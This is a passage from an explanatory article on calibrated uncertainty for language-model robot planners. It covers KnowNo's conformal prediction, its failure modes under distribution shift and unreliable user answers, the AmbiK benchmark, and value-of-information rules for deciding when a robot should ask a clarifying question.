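So far each situation has had a single right option, but a request for a soda has two if the user would be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite. KnowNo then calibrates on whichever acceptable option the planner scores highest, and the guarantee becomes that the set contains this option. If only the Coke passes the cut-off, the robot can fetch it without asking. If several options pass, the robot lists them in order of confidence and asks the user to choose the first acceptable one. In a task with several steps, the guarantee depends on the user following that order, because a different acceptable choice could lead to steps that the calibration didn't cover.

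An office-kitchen example from Ren and colleagues shows the difference. The instruction was "Bring me a bag of chips", and any of the three kinds on the counter would do. KnowNo kept only the option of fetching the multigrain chips, so the robot could do that without asking. A simpler method kept two options, fetching the multigrain chips or putting the jalapeño chips in the recycling bin, so the robot would have asked the user to choose between them.

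Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the same rank formula but calibrate with the opposite aim. Their score penalises the model for leaving out even one suitable option, which pushes the robot to ask about the whole range of plausible choices instead of guessing at an unstated preference. The better approach depends on whether the options are interchangeable to the user. Someone who wants a snack may not care which chips the robot brings, but someone with a favourite mug probably cares where it goes. KnowNo relies on the person who labels the calibration set to know which case applies.

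### Tests on a simulated table

The original experiments date from 2023 and mostly used Google's PaLM 2, so the help rates come from models that are now several generations old. The comparison between methods is more likely to still hold than the rates are.

In simulation, a robot arm rearranged three blocks and three bowls in response to instructions that were vague about an object's name, a number or a position. "Put the yellow block next to the green bowl" was a typical vague position, where the user had one of four sides in mind. The researchers ran 200 trials for each method on each kind of vagueness and compared KnowNo with five alternatives:

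- A *running total* (the researchers' name is Simple Set) adds options from the most to the least likely until their confidence scores sum to more than 1 − ε.
- A *vote* (Ensemble Set) does the same with the share of answers from 20 differently worded queries.
- A *listed set* (Prompt Set) comes from asking the model to write down all the options that might be right.
- A *certainty label* (Binary) has the model mark its own plan as certain or uncertain.
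- A robot that *never asks* always carries out the top option.

The running total is the fairest comparison because it uses the same confidence scores. On the mug and the plate, it makes the same decisions as the conformal rule. At a target of 80%, the plate's best option is enough (0.81), while the mug needs two (0.48 + 0.34 = 0.82), and at 90% both need more than one. The methods' decisions differ when the scores are wrong. Suppose a planner gives its top option 0.95 every time and is right only 60% of the time. With a 90% target, the running total lets the robot act alone on every instruction and fail on 40% of them. Under the conformal rule, the right option would score 0.05 or less in about 40% of the calibration situations, so the rule would lower its cut-off.

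KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85% across the three kinds of vagueness, and the alternatives missed it by more as the instructions grew vaguer. The listed set did worst, succeeding only 35% of the time on instructions with vague positions. Ren and colleagues then varied the target and compared how much help each method needed to reach the same success rate. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than the running total, with the largest savings on the vaguest instructions. The 24% figure applies only at certain success levels and is probably a difference in percentage points, because the researchers' percentages for their robot trials are calculated that way.

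### Tests on real robots

In the first robot trial, which involved a household's preferences more directly, an arm had to sort toy food onto a blue plate for things the user liked and a green plate for things they disliked. It sorted three items at a time, out of 28. The simulated user liked eggs, vegetables and most fruit, and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The planner's prompt named only five liked items and five disliked ones. Peaches were among the dislikes, so assuming that the user liked all fruit would sometimes be wrong.

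In the second trial, a wheeled robot with an arm worked in an office kitchen with drawers, a microwave and bins for recycling, compost and landfill. Some instructions were clear, some had several good answers, some didn't say which drawer to use, and some could lead to an unsafe action. The target success rate was 75% in the food trial and 85% in the kitchen trial. To make the comparison fair, the researchers loosened the running-total method until its plans were right as often in simulation as KnowNo's, then compared how much help each method needed.

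| Trial and method | Right plans | Completed tasks | Average options kept | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.58 of steps |
| Food, running total | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 0.72 of steps |
| Food, never asks | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 of tasks |
| Kitchen, running total | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |

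KnowNo sorted the food successfully in 74% of tasks, almost exactly the target. But with only 50 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%, so the result can't confirm the guarantee precisely. KnowNo reduced help by 14 percentage points. If the researchers had left the running total at the nominal 75% target, the robot would have asked at 87% of steps.

The result looks less impressive to the user, because the robot needed help in 92% of the food-sorting tasks. This follows almost directly from the rate per step. If a robot asks at 58% of steps and a task has three steps, the chance of finishing without a question is about 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or 7%. With the running total, the robot asked in every task. An owner would have to stay within earshot with either method, but would answer fewer questions with KnowNo.

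In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the target success rate, but its rate of completed tasks fell short, at 76%. The arm carried out its movements correctly only about 86% of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover physical errors such as dropping a can.

The kitchen figures also allow a rough estimate of how many questions were useful. The planner's first choice was right in 62% of tasks. When the robot asked questions in 67% of tasks, the share of right plans rose to 87%. So out of every 67 questions, about 25 turned a wrong plan into a right one, and most of the others confirmed what the robot would have done anyway. The robot couldn't have known in advance which questions would change its plan. If the user might mean either of two drawers, a guess is right half the time, so asking is reasonable even when the answer confirms the guess.

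Some of the robot's successes without asking were also lucky. Told to "put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers, KnowNo kept a single option, the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the user meant. Ren and colleagues present the case as an example of the model's bias towards top drawers. A set with one option therefore doesn't prove that the instruction was clear. The guarantee limits how often the robot is wrong over all its tasks, so the robot can still guess badly on one type of instruction if it does well enough on the rest.

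A smaller experiment used two arms with limited reach, one on each side of a table, and only deliberately ambiguous instructions. In one example, the robot had to pass a mango to a user who said only that they were "next to the bin", when there was a bin at each end. In ten trials, the robot asked nine times and succeeded nine times.

KnowNo also met its target with GPT-3.5, despite that model's letter bias. In a test without a physical robot, 87% of the kitchen plans were right, because the calibration made up for the model's poorer scores with more questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) used KnowNo as a baseline and found that it also followed the target success rate, but it asked about clear instructions much more often than a planner that first had the model reason about what was ambiguous.

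### Fewer options or fewer questions

KnowNo's second guarantee, that it keeps help to a minimum, depends on a theorem by Sadinle and colleagues that assumes the planner's confidence scores are the true probabilities. Keeping an option adds one item to the set and raises coverage by the probability that the option is right. To reach a given coverage with the fewest items, KnowNo should therefore take the most probable options first, across all situations, and stop when the total is high enough. That amounts to using one cut-off for all situations, which is KnowNo's rule. Ren and colleagues suggest that the assumption about scores may be a good approximation for large language models, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's letter bias. Bad scores invalidate the guarantee of minimal help, though not the coverage guarantee.

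Even with perfect scores, KnowNo minimizes the average number of options in the set, whereas a user is more likely to care how often the robot interrupts. A robot can be better by KnowNo's measure and still ask more questions. Over ten instructions, a robot that keeps two options every time has an average of 2.0 and asks ten questions. A robot that keeps one option seven times and five options three times has a higher average, 2.2, but asks only three questions.

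In the kitchen experiment, a version of PaLM 2 with extra training in following instructions cut the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, mainly by producing fewer sets of three or four, but the help rate stayed at 67%. Users would have had shorter lists to read but just as many interruptions. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest, as future work, changing the method to produce as many single-option sets as possible.

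Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) have since developed such a method in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, though not for robots. They give every set a penalty, with a small amount for each option and a fixed amount of 1 if there is more than one. For each situation in the calibration set, they compute the smallest weight on coverage that would justify the penalty for including the right option. That weight replaces "1 minus the confidence" as the nonconformity score, and the ranking and the guarantee stay the same. Because the fixed penalty applies as soon as a set has a second option, the method delays adding that option as long as possible, then often adds several at once.

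They tested it on general-knowledge questions with four possible answers, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a coverage target of 95%. With KnowNo's score, 67.5% of the sets had more than one answer, and the average set had 2.43. With the new score, 58.7% had more than one, and the average rose slightly, to 2.48. If each set had been a robot's decision, the user would have faced about nine fewer questions per hundred instructions. Dropping the penalty per option lowered the share to 54.4%, but then a set contains either one answer or all of them. A robot using that rule in a kitchen with eight cupboards would ask less often, but each question would list all eight.

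## Where the conformal guarantee fails, and the repairs

A robot that meets an 85% success target in testing can do much worse in a particular kitchen. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the calibration set, that the scene description is right, that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, and that the user answers its questions correctly. Even when all of this holds, the target is an average over many situations, so the success rate for a particular user or object can be lower.

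### A kitchen unlike the others

Suppose a manufacturer labels its calibration situations in kitchens where mugs are kept in cupboards, then sells a robot to someone who keeps them on open shelves. The planner may still be confident that a mug belongs in a cupboard, but it will be wrong far more often. The counting argument behind the guarantee no longer applies, because nonconformity scores from this home will tend to rank near the top of the calibration scores.

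Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured the effect with simulated robots that follow written directions through scanned buildings. At each step of a route, a navigation program scores the possible next moves. They calibrated on the worst step of each route, much as KnowNo does with whole tasks, but first divided every nonconformity score by 2 minus the program's highest confidence at that step. This keeps more moves as options when the highest confidence is low. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When the calibration routes came from buildings in the program's training data and the test routes from new buildings, coverage missed the target in five of the six combinations of program and dataset.

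Checking only single steps would have hidden the problem. With a program called DUET and a 90% target, the set contained the right move at 96.5% of steps in new buildings, although it held 6.7 moves on average. DUET still missed its target for whole routes, because a route counts as covered only if the set contains the right move at every step. A household robot could likewise look reliable on each shelf but miss its target for putting away all the dishes.

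Feliren and colleagues point to an existing repair, weighted conformal prediction, which counts a calibration situation more heavily if situations like it are more common in the new home. In the earlier example with 19 situations and an 80% target, the cut-off came from the 16th score, 0.70. Suppose the five highest scores (0.66 to 0.96) all came from kitchens with open shelves, and such situations are three times as common, relative to the rest, in the new home. Each of the five counts as three, and so does the new situation if it involves an open shelf, for a total of 14 + 15 + 3 = 32. Counting up from the lowest score, the running total first passes 80% of 32, or 25.6, at the score of 0.90. The cut-off falls from 0.30 to 0.10, so the robot now asks about the plate as well as the mug.

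The factor of three is hard to estimate because a robot that has just arrived has seen little of the home. Weighting also corrects only for changes in how often each kind of situation comes up. It doesn't help when the same situation has a different right answer in the new home, as happens when personal preferences differ. Other methods leave the mismatch uncorrected and bound how far coverage can fall.

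Coverage doesn't always drop in new surroundings. Wang and colleagues calibrated their CoFineLLM planner on a grid of keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on a smaller grid of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Coverage over 80 tasks was 98.1%, above the 95% target. The robot asked for help in 6% of steps on the new grid, against 9.7% on the old one, so the new tasks were probably easier. *Introspective Planning* tested KnowNo on 100 kitchen tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, with a target of 85% success. KnowNo reached the target with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 it succeeded in 80% of the tasks, compared with 83% of familiar ones, but with so few tasks a difference of a few points could be chance. Whether coverage holds in a new home probably depends on whether that home is harder for the planner than the old ones, which nobody knows in advance.

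### An average over mugs and over users

Suppose a robot has 90% coverage overall, and 85% of its decisions concern plates, pans and cutlery, for which coverage is 98%. Coverage for the other 15%, which concern mugs, can be as low as about 45%. The same arithmetic applies to groups of users. If most users are right-handed, a robot can meet its overall target while regularly putting the kettle on the wrong side for left-handed users.

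An engineer could calibrate mugs separately, which would give a 90% guarantee for mugs specifically. But each category would then need its own calibration set, with at least nine situations for a 90% target and far more for a dependable cut-off.

To give one user a guarantee, the engineer would have to calibrate the robot in that user's home. Ren and colleagues took only about 14 seconds to label a single decision and 36 to label a longer task, but they worked through prepared scenes. In a home, the robot has to wait for situations to arise. At ten labelled decisions a day, collecting a set of 400 like theirs would take 40 days.

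A smaller set is possible but risky. With nine situations, the minimum for a 90% target, the robot's real coverage in that home has a 13% chance of being below 80%. With 99 situations, that chance drops to less than 1%, and real coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%. These figures assume that the situations are independent draws, but in a single home they aren't, because the same objects, such as a particular mug, appear every day.

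A user who has explained 400 decisions has told the robot where nearly everything goes, so a simple record of the answers would probably prevent more questions than a better cut-off. But the record would change the planner's scores, so the old cut-off would no longer fit them. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues, whose robot learns new movements from its user, recalibrate after it learns.

### Written reasoning that sharpens the scores

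Better scores would reduce both needless questions and confident mistakes without a new calibration set for every home. *Introspective Planning* measures the two problems separately. The *over-asking rate* is the share of clear instructions on which the robot is unsure and asks. The *overstepping rate* is the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong. A plain success rate doesn't reveal needless questions, because they still count as successes if the right option is on the list.

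The method starts with 400 labelled tasks. For each one, a language model receives the scene, the instruction, the candidate steps and the ones a person marked as valid, and it explains in writing why those are valid. If the instruction is to put a tray in the oven and the counter holds a metal tray and a plastic one, the explanation would be that only the metal tray is suitable because plastic melts. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored instructions closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt with their explanations. The model then writes candidate steps and reasons about them in the same way. It can either name the valid steps directly or score the candidates for the conformal filter.

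The main test used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, some with safety risks. The target success rate for the conformal versions was 85%.

| Method | Success | Asked | Over-asking | Overstepping | Exactly the valid options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Retrieved reasoning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Retrieved reasoning, direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |
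| Worked examples only, direct answer | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it asked about half of the clear instructions and was wrong in about a third of its confident decisions. Retrieved reasoning nearly eliminated the needless questions and reduced the confident mistakes, with the same statistical guarantee. The last column shows whether a question would have been sensible. A robot gets credit for asking even if it asks the wrong question, such as offering Coke, Sprite and an apple to someone who wants a soda.

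The version without a guarantee did best on every measure except the number of questions, and it asked none about clear instructions. *Introspective Planning* attributes the gap to conformal prediction being more conservative. That explains the extra over-asking but not the extra overstepping. A single cut-off for all situations can be too low for one instruction, letting in an irrelevant option, and too high for another, removing the right one. An owner has to choose between a robot with a guaranteed average and one that did better on this test but has no guarantee.

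The explanations work only if people have marked the right answers first. When the planner retrieved explanations that the model had written without those marked answers, its direct answers overstepped in 26.1% of confident decisions, compared with 3.8% when the model had them. The stored tasks should also be separate from the calibration set. Otherwise the planner could look up the answers during calibration and score better than it would in a new kitchen. About 100 stored tasks gave satisfactory results in the ordinary kitchen tests, so a household might build a collection from its own answers, though nobody has tested that here.

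### Fine-tuning for shorter lists

CoFineLLM changes the model itself. During training, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for prediction sets with more than one action:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The ordinary loss falls as the model becomes more confident in the right action. The penalty is the amount by which the strongest wrong action exceeds the cut-off. It is close to zero if no wrong action exceeds the cut-off, or if the right action isn't in the set. The weight λ was 0.1 in the main test.

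In the earlier mug example, the cut-off is 0.30, the cupboard scores 0.48 and the open shelf scores 0.34. If the cupboard is right, the penalty is about 0.04, and training lowers the shelf's score. If the right place is a hook that scored only 0.11, the hook isn't in the set, so there is almost no penalty and training uses the ordinary loss to raise the hook's score. The model therefore learns to score the right place highly before it learns to narrow the set. As the model's scores change, the software recalculates the cut-off from 400 calibration tasks.

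The order matters in practice. The researchers also tried a loss designed for image classifiers, which penalizes long lists from the start. The untrained model was so confident in its wrong answers that small adjustments hardly changed this loss, and training stalled with the robot asking at every step.

At a 95% target, CoFineLLM raised the share of tasks that the robot planned without asking a question to 49.8%, from 41.2% with ordinary training. The benefit shrinks as the target gets stricter. At 85%, the robot asked at 1.0% of steps instead of 3.7%, but at 96% it asked at 13.3% instead of 14.4%.

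These tasks used a grid world and instructions like "pick up the yellow ball", where the words determine the right action. Training cannot make the right action clear when it depends on a preference the instruction doesn't specify, such as where a household keeps its mugs. If a model learned to name one place confidently, calibration would lower the cut-off until the other likely places were back on the list.

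### AmbiK: a thousand pairs of kitchen instructions

The tests so far don't show whether calibrated planners can tell an unclear instruction from a clear one in a crowded kitchen, so Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK to find out. KnowNo's scenes have three or four objects, while AmbiK's average about 23, not counting appliances.

The researchers listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items, grouped them by similarity, and drew groups at random to make 1,000 scenes. Each group contributes at least three similar items, so most scenes have several mugs, yoghurts or pies that could be confused. A Mistral language model wrote clear tasks, and the researchers picked one per scene. ChatGPT then reworded each task to make it ambiguous and added a clarifying question and its answer. For example, a request for coffee in a ceramic mug became a request for coffee in "a mug", in a kitchen that also has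 a glass one. Three people checked the results and agreed on more than 95% of their annotations.

Preferences make up 42% of the pairs, common sense 42.5%, and safety (such as choosing a microwave-safe plate) 15.5%. The scoring counts asking a question as correct only for preferences.

The researchers tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods. *LAP* multiplies the planner's scores by an estimate of whether each step is possible and safe. *LofreeCP* uses how often an answer recurs across samples and how similar the samples are, so it needs no token probabilities. They also tested two methods that KnowNo was originally compared with, the certainty label and a robot that never asks. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are all old now. The conformal methods used 100 tasks for calibration and a target of 80%. The table shows the share of tasks on which each method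 asked.

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 2 | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama 3 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
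| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Certainty label, any model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No method asked noticeably more often about preferences than about clear instructions. Some asked about nearly everything and others about nothing. LofreeCP with Llama 3 did best, producing a larger prediction set for the ambiguous task in a pair 44% of the time. Since that planner asked about clear and ambiguous tasks at almost the same rate, chance could explain much of this result.

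Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfident models, especially the GPT ones, which put nearly all their probability on one option. Overconfidence can't fully explain KnowNo's zeros, because confident errors on the calibration tasks should lower the cut-off and make the robot ask more. The scoring may have contributed, because it counts a set as a question only if it contains two or more options. A robot with an empty set has nothing to carry out and would have to stop or ask, but the table counts it as not asking. The planner's list of candidates may also have left out the right step in many of these longer tasks.

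KnowNo did much better when the researchers reran it with GPT-3.5 on its original tasks, succeeding in 79% of them and asking in at least 80%. AmbiK is therefore good evidence that results from simple scenes don't carry over to crowded ones, but weaker evidence about what goes wrong in the conformal step.

### What the robot sees and what it can do

AmbiK gives the planner a complete and accurate list of objects. A real robot depends on its cameras, which can miss a chip in a mug's rim. The planner may then assign high confidence to the wrong place to put the mug.

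The guarantee can allow for such errors if they also occur in the calibration set. For that, the planner has to receive what the robot's own cameras report, while a person who can see the actual mug marks the right action. Chips that the cameras miss then produce high nonconformity scores, which lower the cut-off, so the robot asks about more mugs, chipped or not. If the engineer writes the scene descriptions by hand, as in AmbiK, calibration leaves out the camera's mistakes. LAP's feasibility check can reject a step that involves a missing object, but it can't replace this calibration because it relies on the same list as the planner.

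KnowNo's guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not its movement, so a robot can see the mug correctly and still fail to put it where the user wants it. Yuan and colleagues include the movement in the calibration with a method they call uncertainty-aware policy steering.

As explained earlier, their planner chooses between worded descriptions of predicted results, which it scores by what the user might want. The arm generates ten possible movements at a time, and a world model, a program trained to predict what the camera will show next, plays each one forward. The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above". The conformal filter then leads to one of three responses:

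- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, the robot asks the user what they meant, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and scores the options again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the user to take over the arm and show it the movement.

Suppose a user wants the wine glasses on the high shelf and all ten predicted movements end on the low one. The last option lets the robot ask for a demonstration instead of choosing among ten wrong movements or asking a question whose answer it couldn't act on. A small additional model then learns the difference between the user's movement and the robot's own. Afterwards, when the software classifies the correction as relevant, only half of the candidate movements include it, so that the robot keeps its old skills.

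The researchers calibrated on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, and tested on 40. In one physical task, the arm had to put a cup in a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty". An earlier steering method without calibration had improved success by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but by only 15 on ambiguous ones. With the new method, asking the user added another 15 points on ambiguous instructions, and learning from the user's demonstrations added 15 more. With 20 trials of each kind, a 15-point gain is three more successes, so these gains are rough estimates.

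The method also needed less physical help. Users controlled the arm for about 6% of each run in the cup task, compared with 10% when they stepped in whenever they saw fit and 16% when the robot called for help because several versions of its control program gave conflicting outputs. The 6% counts each spoken question as one time step of physical help, which probably understates the burden on someone who has to stop cooking to answer.

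The guarantee still depends on the descriptions matching what the movements would do. If the world model predicts that the glass will land safely on the shelf when it would actually tip over, the robot can confidently make a mistake.

### When the user's answer is wrong

A user who is busy or looking the other way may say "left cupboard" and mean the right one. KnowNo and the method of Wang and colleagues both depend on the user picking correctly from the list. Feliren and colleagues tested asking with a simulated helper who knows the whole building and never errs. Their robot's success rose from 71.2% to 98.8% when it asked at every step with more than one option, which was at most 68.7% of steps, depending on how they counted a request. A human helper would probably not do as well.

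Suppose a robot with an 85% target asks one question in 67% of its tasks, and its user picks the wrong option 5% of the time. Wrong answers then spoil about 3.4% of tasks, and the guarantee drops to just under 82%. The loss is larger on long jobs, since a user who is right 95% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The engineer could calibrate to a stricter target to compensate, but the robot would then ask more questions and get more wrong answers.

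The other repair is to treat an answer as evidence that may be false. Cheng and colleagues do this, without conformal prediction, for statements about where an object is. Their rule for when to ask takes the user's reliability into account. When either kind of mistake costs the same, the expected loss from asking is

cost of the question + (chance of no usable answer × loss from guessing) + (chance of a wrong answer × loss from a mistake)

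In one of their settings, the penalty is 1.75 for a question and 6 for a mistake, so guessing between two equally likely places has an expected loss of 3. If the user always answers correctly, asking has a loss of 1.75 and is clearly better. If the user gives a usable answer 70% of the time and 90% of those answers are right, asking has an expected loss of 1.75 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 6 = 3.07, so guessing is slightly better.

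The researchers compared several rules in 340 simulated scenarios with unreliable speakers. A robot that treated the speaker as fully reliable made the wrong decision in 7.6% of them. A robot given the speaker's actual reliability made no mistakes, mostly because it went to look in 306 of the 340 cases. A third version used counts of where objects usually are, so it could check less often, but it made four mistakes. The reliability figures were settings in the simulation, so the study doesn't show how often real people answer wrongly.

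A robot can check whether a saltshaker is in the cupboard by looking, but looking is less useful for finding out what a user wants. If a user says "throw it away" while thinking of a different mug, the robot won't discover the misunderstanding by inspecting the kitchen. Its best check may be to show the user the mug before discarding it.

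## Weighing a question against the cost of a mistake

KnowNo counts every wrong choice as one failure, whether the robot puts a bowl on the wrong shelf or a favourite mug in the bin. The robot also asks just as readily when the owner is on the phone. Alternatively, a robot can assign one penalty to a mistake and another to a question, and ask only when it expects asking to result in a lower total penalty.

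### The basic rule

Suppose the robot's best guess is right with probability p, and a mistake costs L. If the robot acts now, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks first, the answer should reduce that loss, but the question has a cost of its own, c. The robot should therefore ask when

(expected loss from acting now) − (expected loss after the answer) > c

The left-hand side is the *value of information*, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s to judge whether an experiment was worth running. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) links its use in software to Eric Horvitz, whose design principles included using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering the cost of that dialogue.

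In the earlier example of the mug and the plate, suppose a mistake has a loss of 1, a question has a loss of 0.3, and the user always answers correctly. The robot's best guess for the mug is right 48% of the time, so acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.52. This is more than 0.3, so the robot should ask. Its best guess for the plate is right 81% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.19. This is less than 0.3, so the robot should put the plate away without asking.

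Some answers remove only part of the loss. "Where does this mug go?" settles the matter and is worth 0.52. "Does it go in the cupboard by the kettle?" is worth less, because the robot still has to guess if the user says no. Its next guess is the open shelf, which is wrong if the mug belongs in one of the three remaining places. The overall chance of that is 0.18, so the yes-or-no question is worth 0.52 − 0.18 = 0.34, barely more than the cost of asking it.

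The decision can change while the robot's confidence stays the same. If the plate is fragile and a mistake costs 10, the expected loss rises from 0.19 to 1.9, and the robot should ask. It should also ask if three ordinary plates belong together and one answer settles where they all go, because a wrong guess then costs 3 and the expected loss is 0.57. The robot should put the mug away without asking if the user will notice a misplaced mug and say so, and the remark and the robot's second trip together cost 0.4. Acting on the best guess then has an expected loss of 0.52 × 0.4, or about 0.21, which is less than the cost of a question.

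A robot with a fixed confidence threshold would miss all three changes. The table uses a threshold of 0.70, which gives the right decisions for the original mug and plate.

| Case | Confidence | Expected loss from acting | Weighing costs | Fixed threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.48 | 0.52 | asks | asks |
| Plate | 0.81 | 0.19 | acts | acts |
| Fragile plate | 0.81 | 1.90 | asks | acts |
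| Three plates, one answer | 0.81 | 0.57 | asks | acts |
| Mug, easily corrected | 0.48 | 0.21 | acts | asks |

An engineer could set a different threshold for each case. If the user always answers correctly, the right threshold is 1 − c/L, which is 0.97 for the fragile plate, 0.90 for the three plates and 0.25 for the easily corrected mug. But calculating these thresholds requires the same values of c and L as the rule does.

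The case of the three plates matters most in a home, where a robot handles the same objects every day. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household system that estimates how useful a piece of personal knowledge would be later and asks questions whose answers it can reuse, such as "Is there anything special I should know about cleaning this cup?"

### Tests against tuned thresholds

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on software that asks questions before answering. One test mixed two guessing games. The program earned 1 point for identifying the right animal out of 100, and 10 points for identifying the right disease out of 15 from a patient's description. Before each question, a language model estimated how every possible reply would change the probabilities of the possible answers, and the program asked only if the expected gain exceeded the penalty for asking.

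The competing methods asked a fixed number of questions, asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, or never asked. The researchers tried nine settings for the adjustable methods and compared the rule with whichever did best at each penalty for asking. These are the average scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Price of a question | Best competing method | Its score | Value of information |
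|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

No competing method was best at every penalty for asking a question, and an engineer who had tuned one for low penalties would have had to retune it for high ones. The value-of-information rule needed no such tuning, and across all the tasks it matched or beat the best competitor in 18 of 20 comparisons.

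It lost at the two highest prices here, though, and at a price of 0.20 it did worse than asking nothing. With accurate estimates, it shouldn't do worse on average, because the program asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the price. Unless the result is due to chance, the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less well calibrated for the diseases than for the animals, and the diseases account for most of the points. A robot that weighs costs therefore still needs good confidence scores. If plates that score 0.81 are in the right place only 60% of the time, the expected loss is 0.40 and the robot should have asked.

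### When the answer may be vague or wrong

In the mug example, the user always knows the answer and says it clearly. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, allow for vague and wrong answers, as Cheng and colleagues do. Their simulated robot arm has just failed at a task, for example by letting an object slip, and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. Each possible cause has a prepared repair, such as gripping harder.

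Pathak and Krishna measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10 for undoing the damage and starting over, and a question costs 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost of acting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (10 + 1) = 11 − 10p

A scripted person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is therefore

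3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × (10 + 1) = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected cost when the robot's diagnosis has about a 59% chance of being right. At 40%, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so the robot should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

The penalty for asking a question here is three-tenths of the penalty for a mistake, as it was with the mug and the plate. If the person always answered correctly, the threshold would be 0.70 instead of 0.59.

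The threshold also falls sharply as questions become more burdensome. It is 0.82 if a question is as burdensome as 1 retry, 0.59 at 3 retries and 0.24 at 6. At 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna gave these penalties to six small open models that can read images and let them decide whether to ask or act. None adjusted properly. The models diagnosed grasping failures correctly only about a third of the time, so they should have asked when the penalty for a question was less than that for about 5.3 retries, and acted when it was greater. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked, whatever the penalty. Llama 3.2 asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty for asking was low. These models have between 7 and 16 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

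The models' stated confidence did not help with the decision. On every grasping failure, Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend staging some failures before the robot goes into service, measuring how often its diagnosis is right, and using that figure in the formula. This gives one decision for each type of failure, but it can't identify the individual cases in which the robot is likely to be wrong.

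When models asked, a single answer raised the share of correct diagnoses to between 70% and 81% for the four models with recorded results, close to the scripted person's reliability. But that person's answers used almost the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the same information came as an indirect remark, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's share fell from 79% to 54%. The 80% in the formula should therefore represent the chance that the person answers correctly and the robot understands the answer.

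Pathak and Krishna also gave the robot a third choice, reading its own force sensors, which counted as half a retry. A simple program could identify the cause of a grasping failure 99% of the time from the force data, but at most 55% of the time from the camera images. Once a question counted as 6 or more retries, reading the sensors became the best choice for four of the six models. It was never the best choice for the other two. Cosmos-Reason2 could not use a written summary of the readings at all, and Llama 3.2 could use the summary only without the camera images. Sensors are less likely to help with preferences, because they don't record things like where a family likes its mugs.

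### REVOIR: imagining the answer before asking

Pathak and Krishna's robot chooses from a short list of causes. For open-ended requests, the robot must also come up with the possible meanings and the questions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model do both. Their method, REVOIR, works in four steps:

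1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants (five in the main test) and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The software rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts a response and scores it against each guess. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines what the user would answer if each guess were true, revises the weights, then drafts and scores a new response. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
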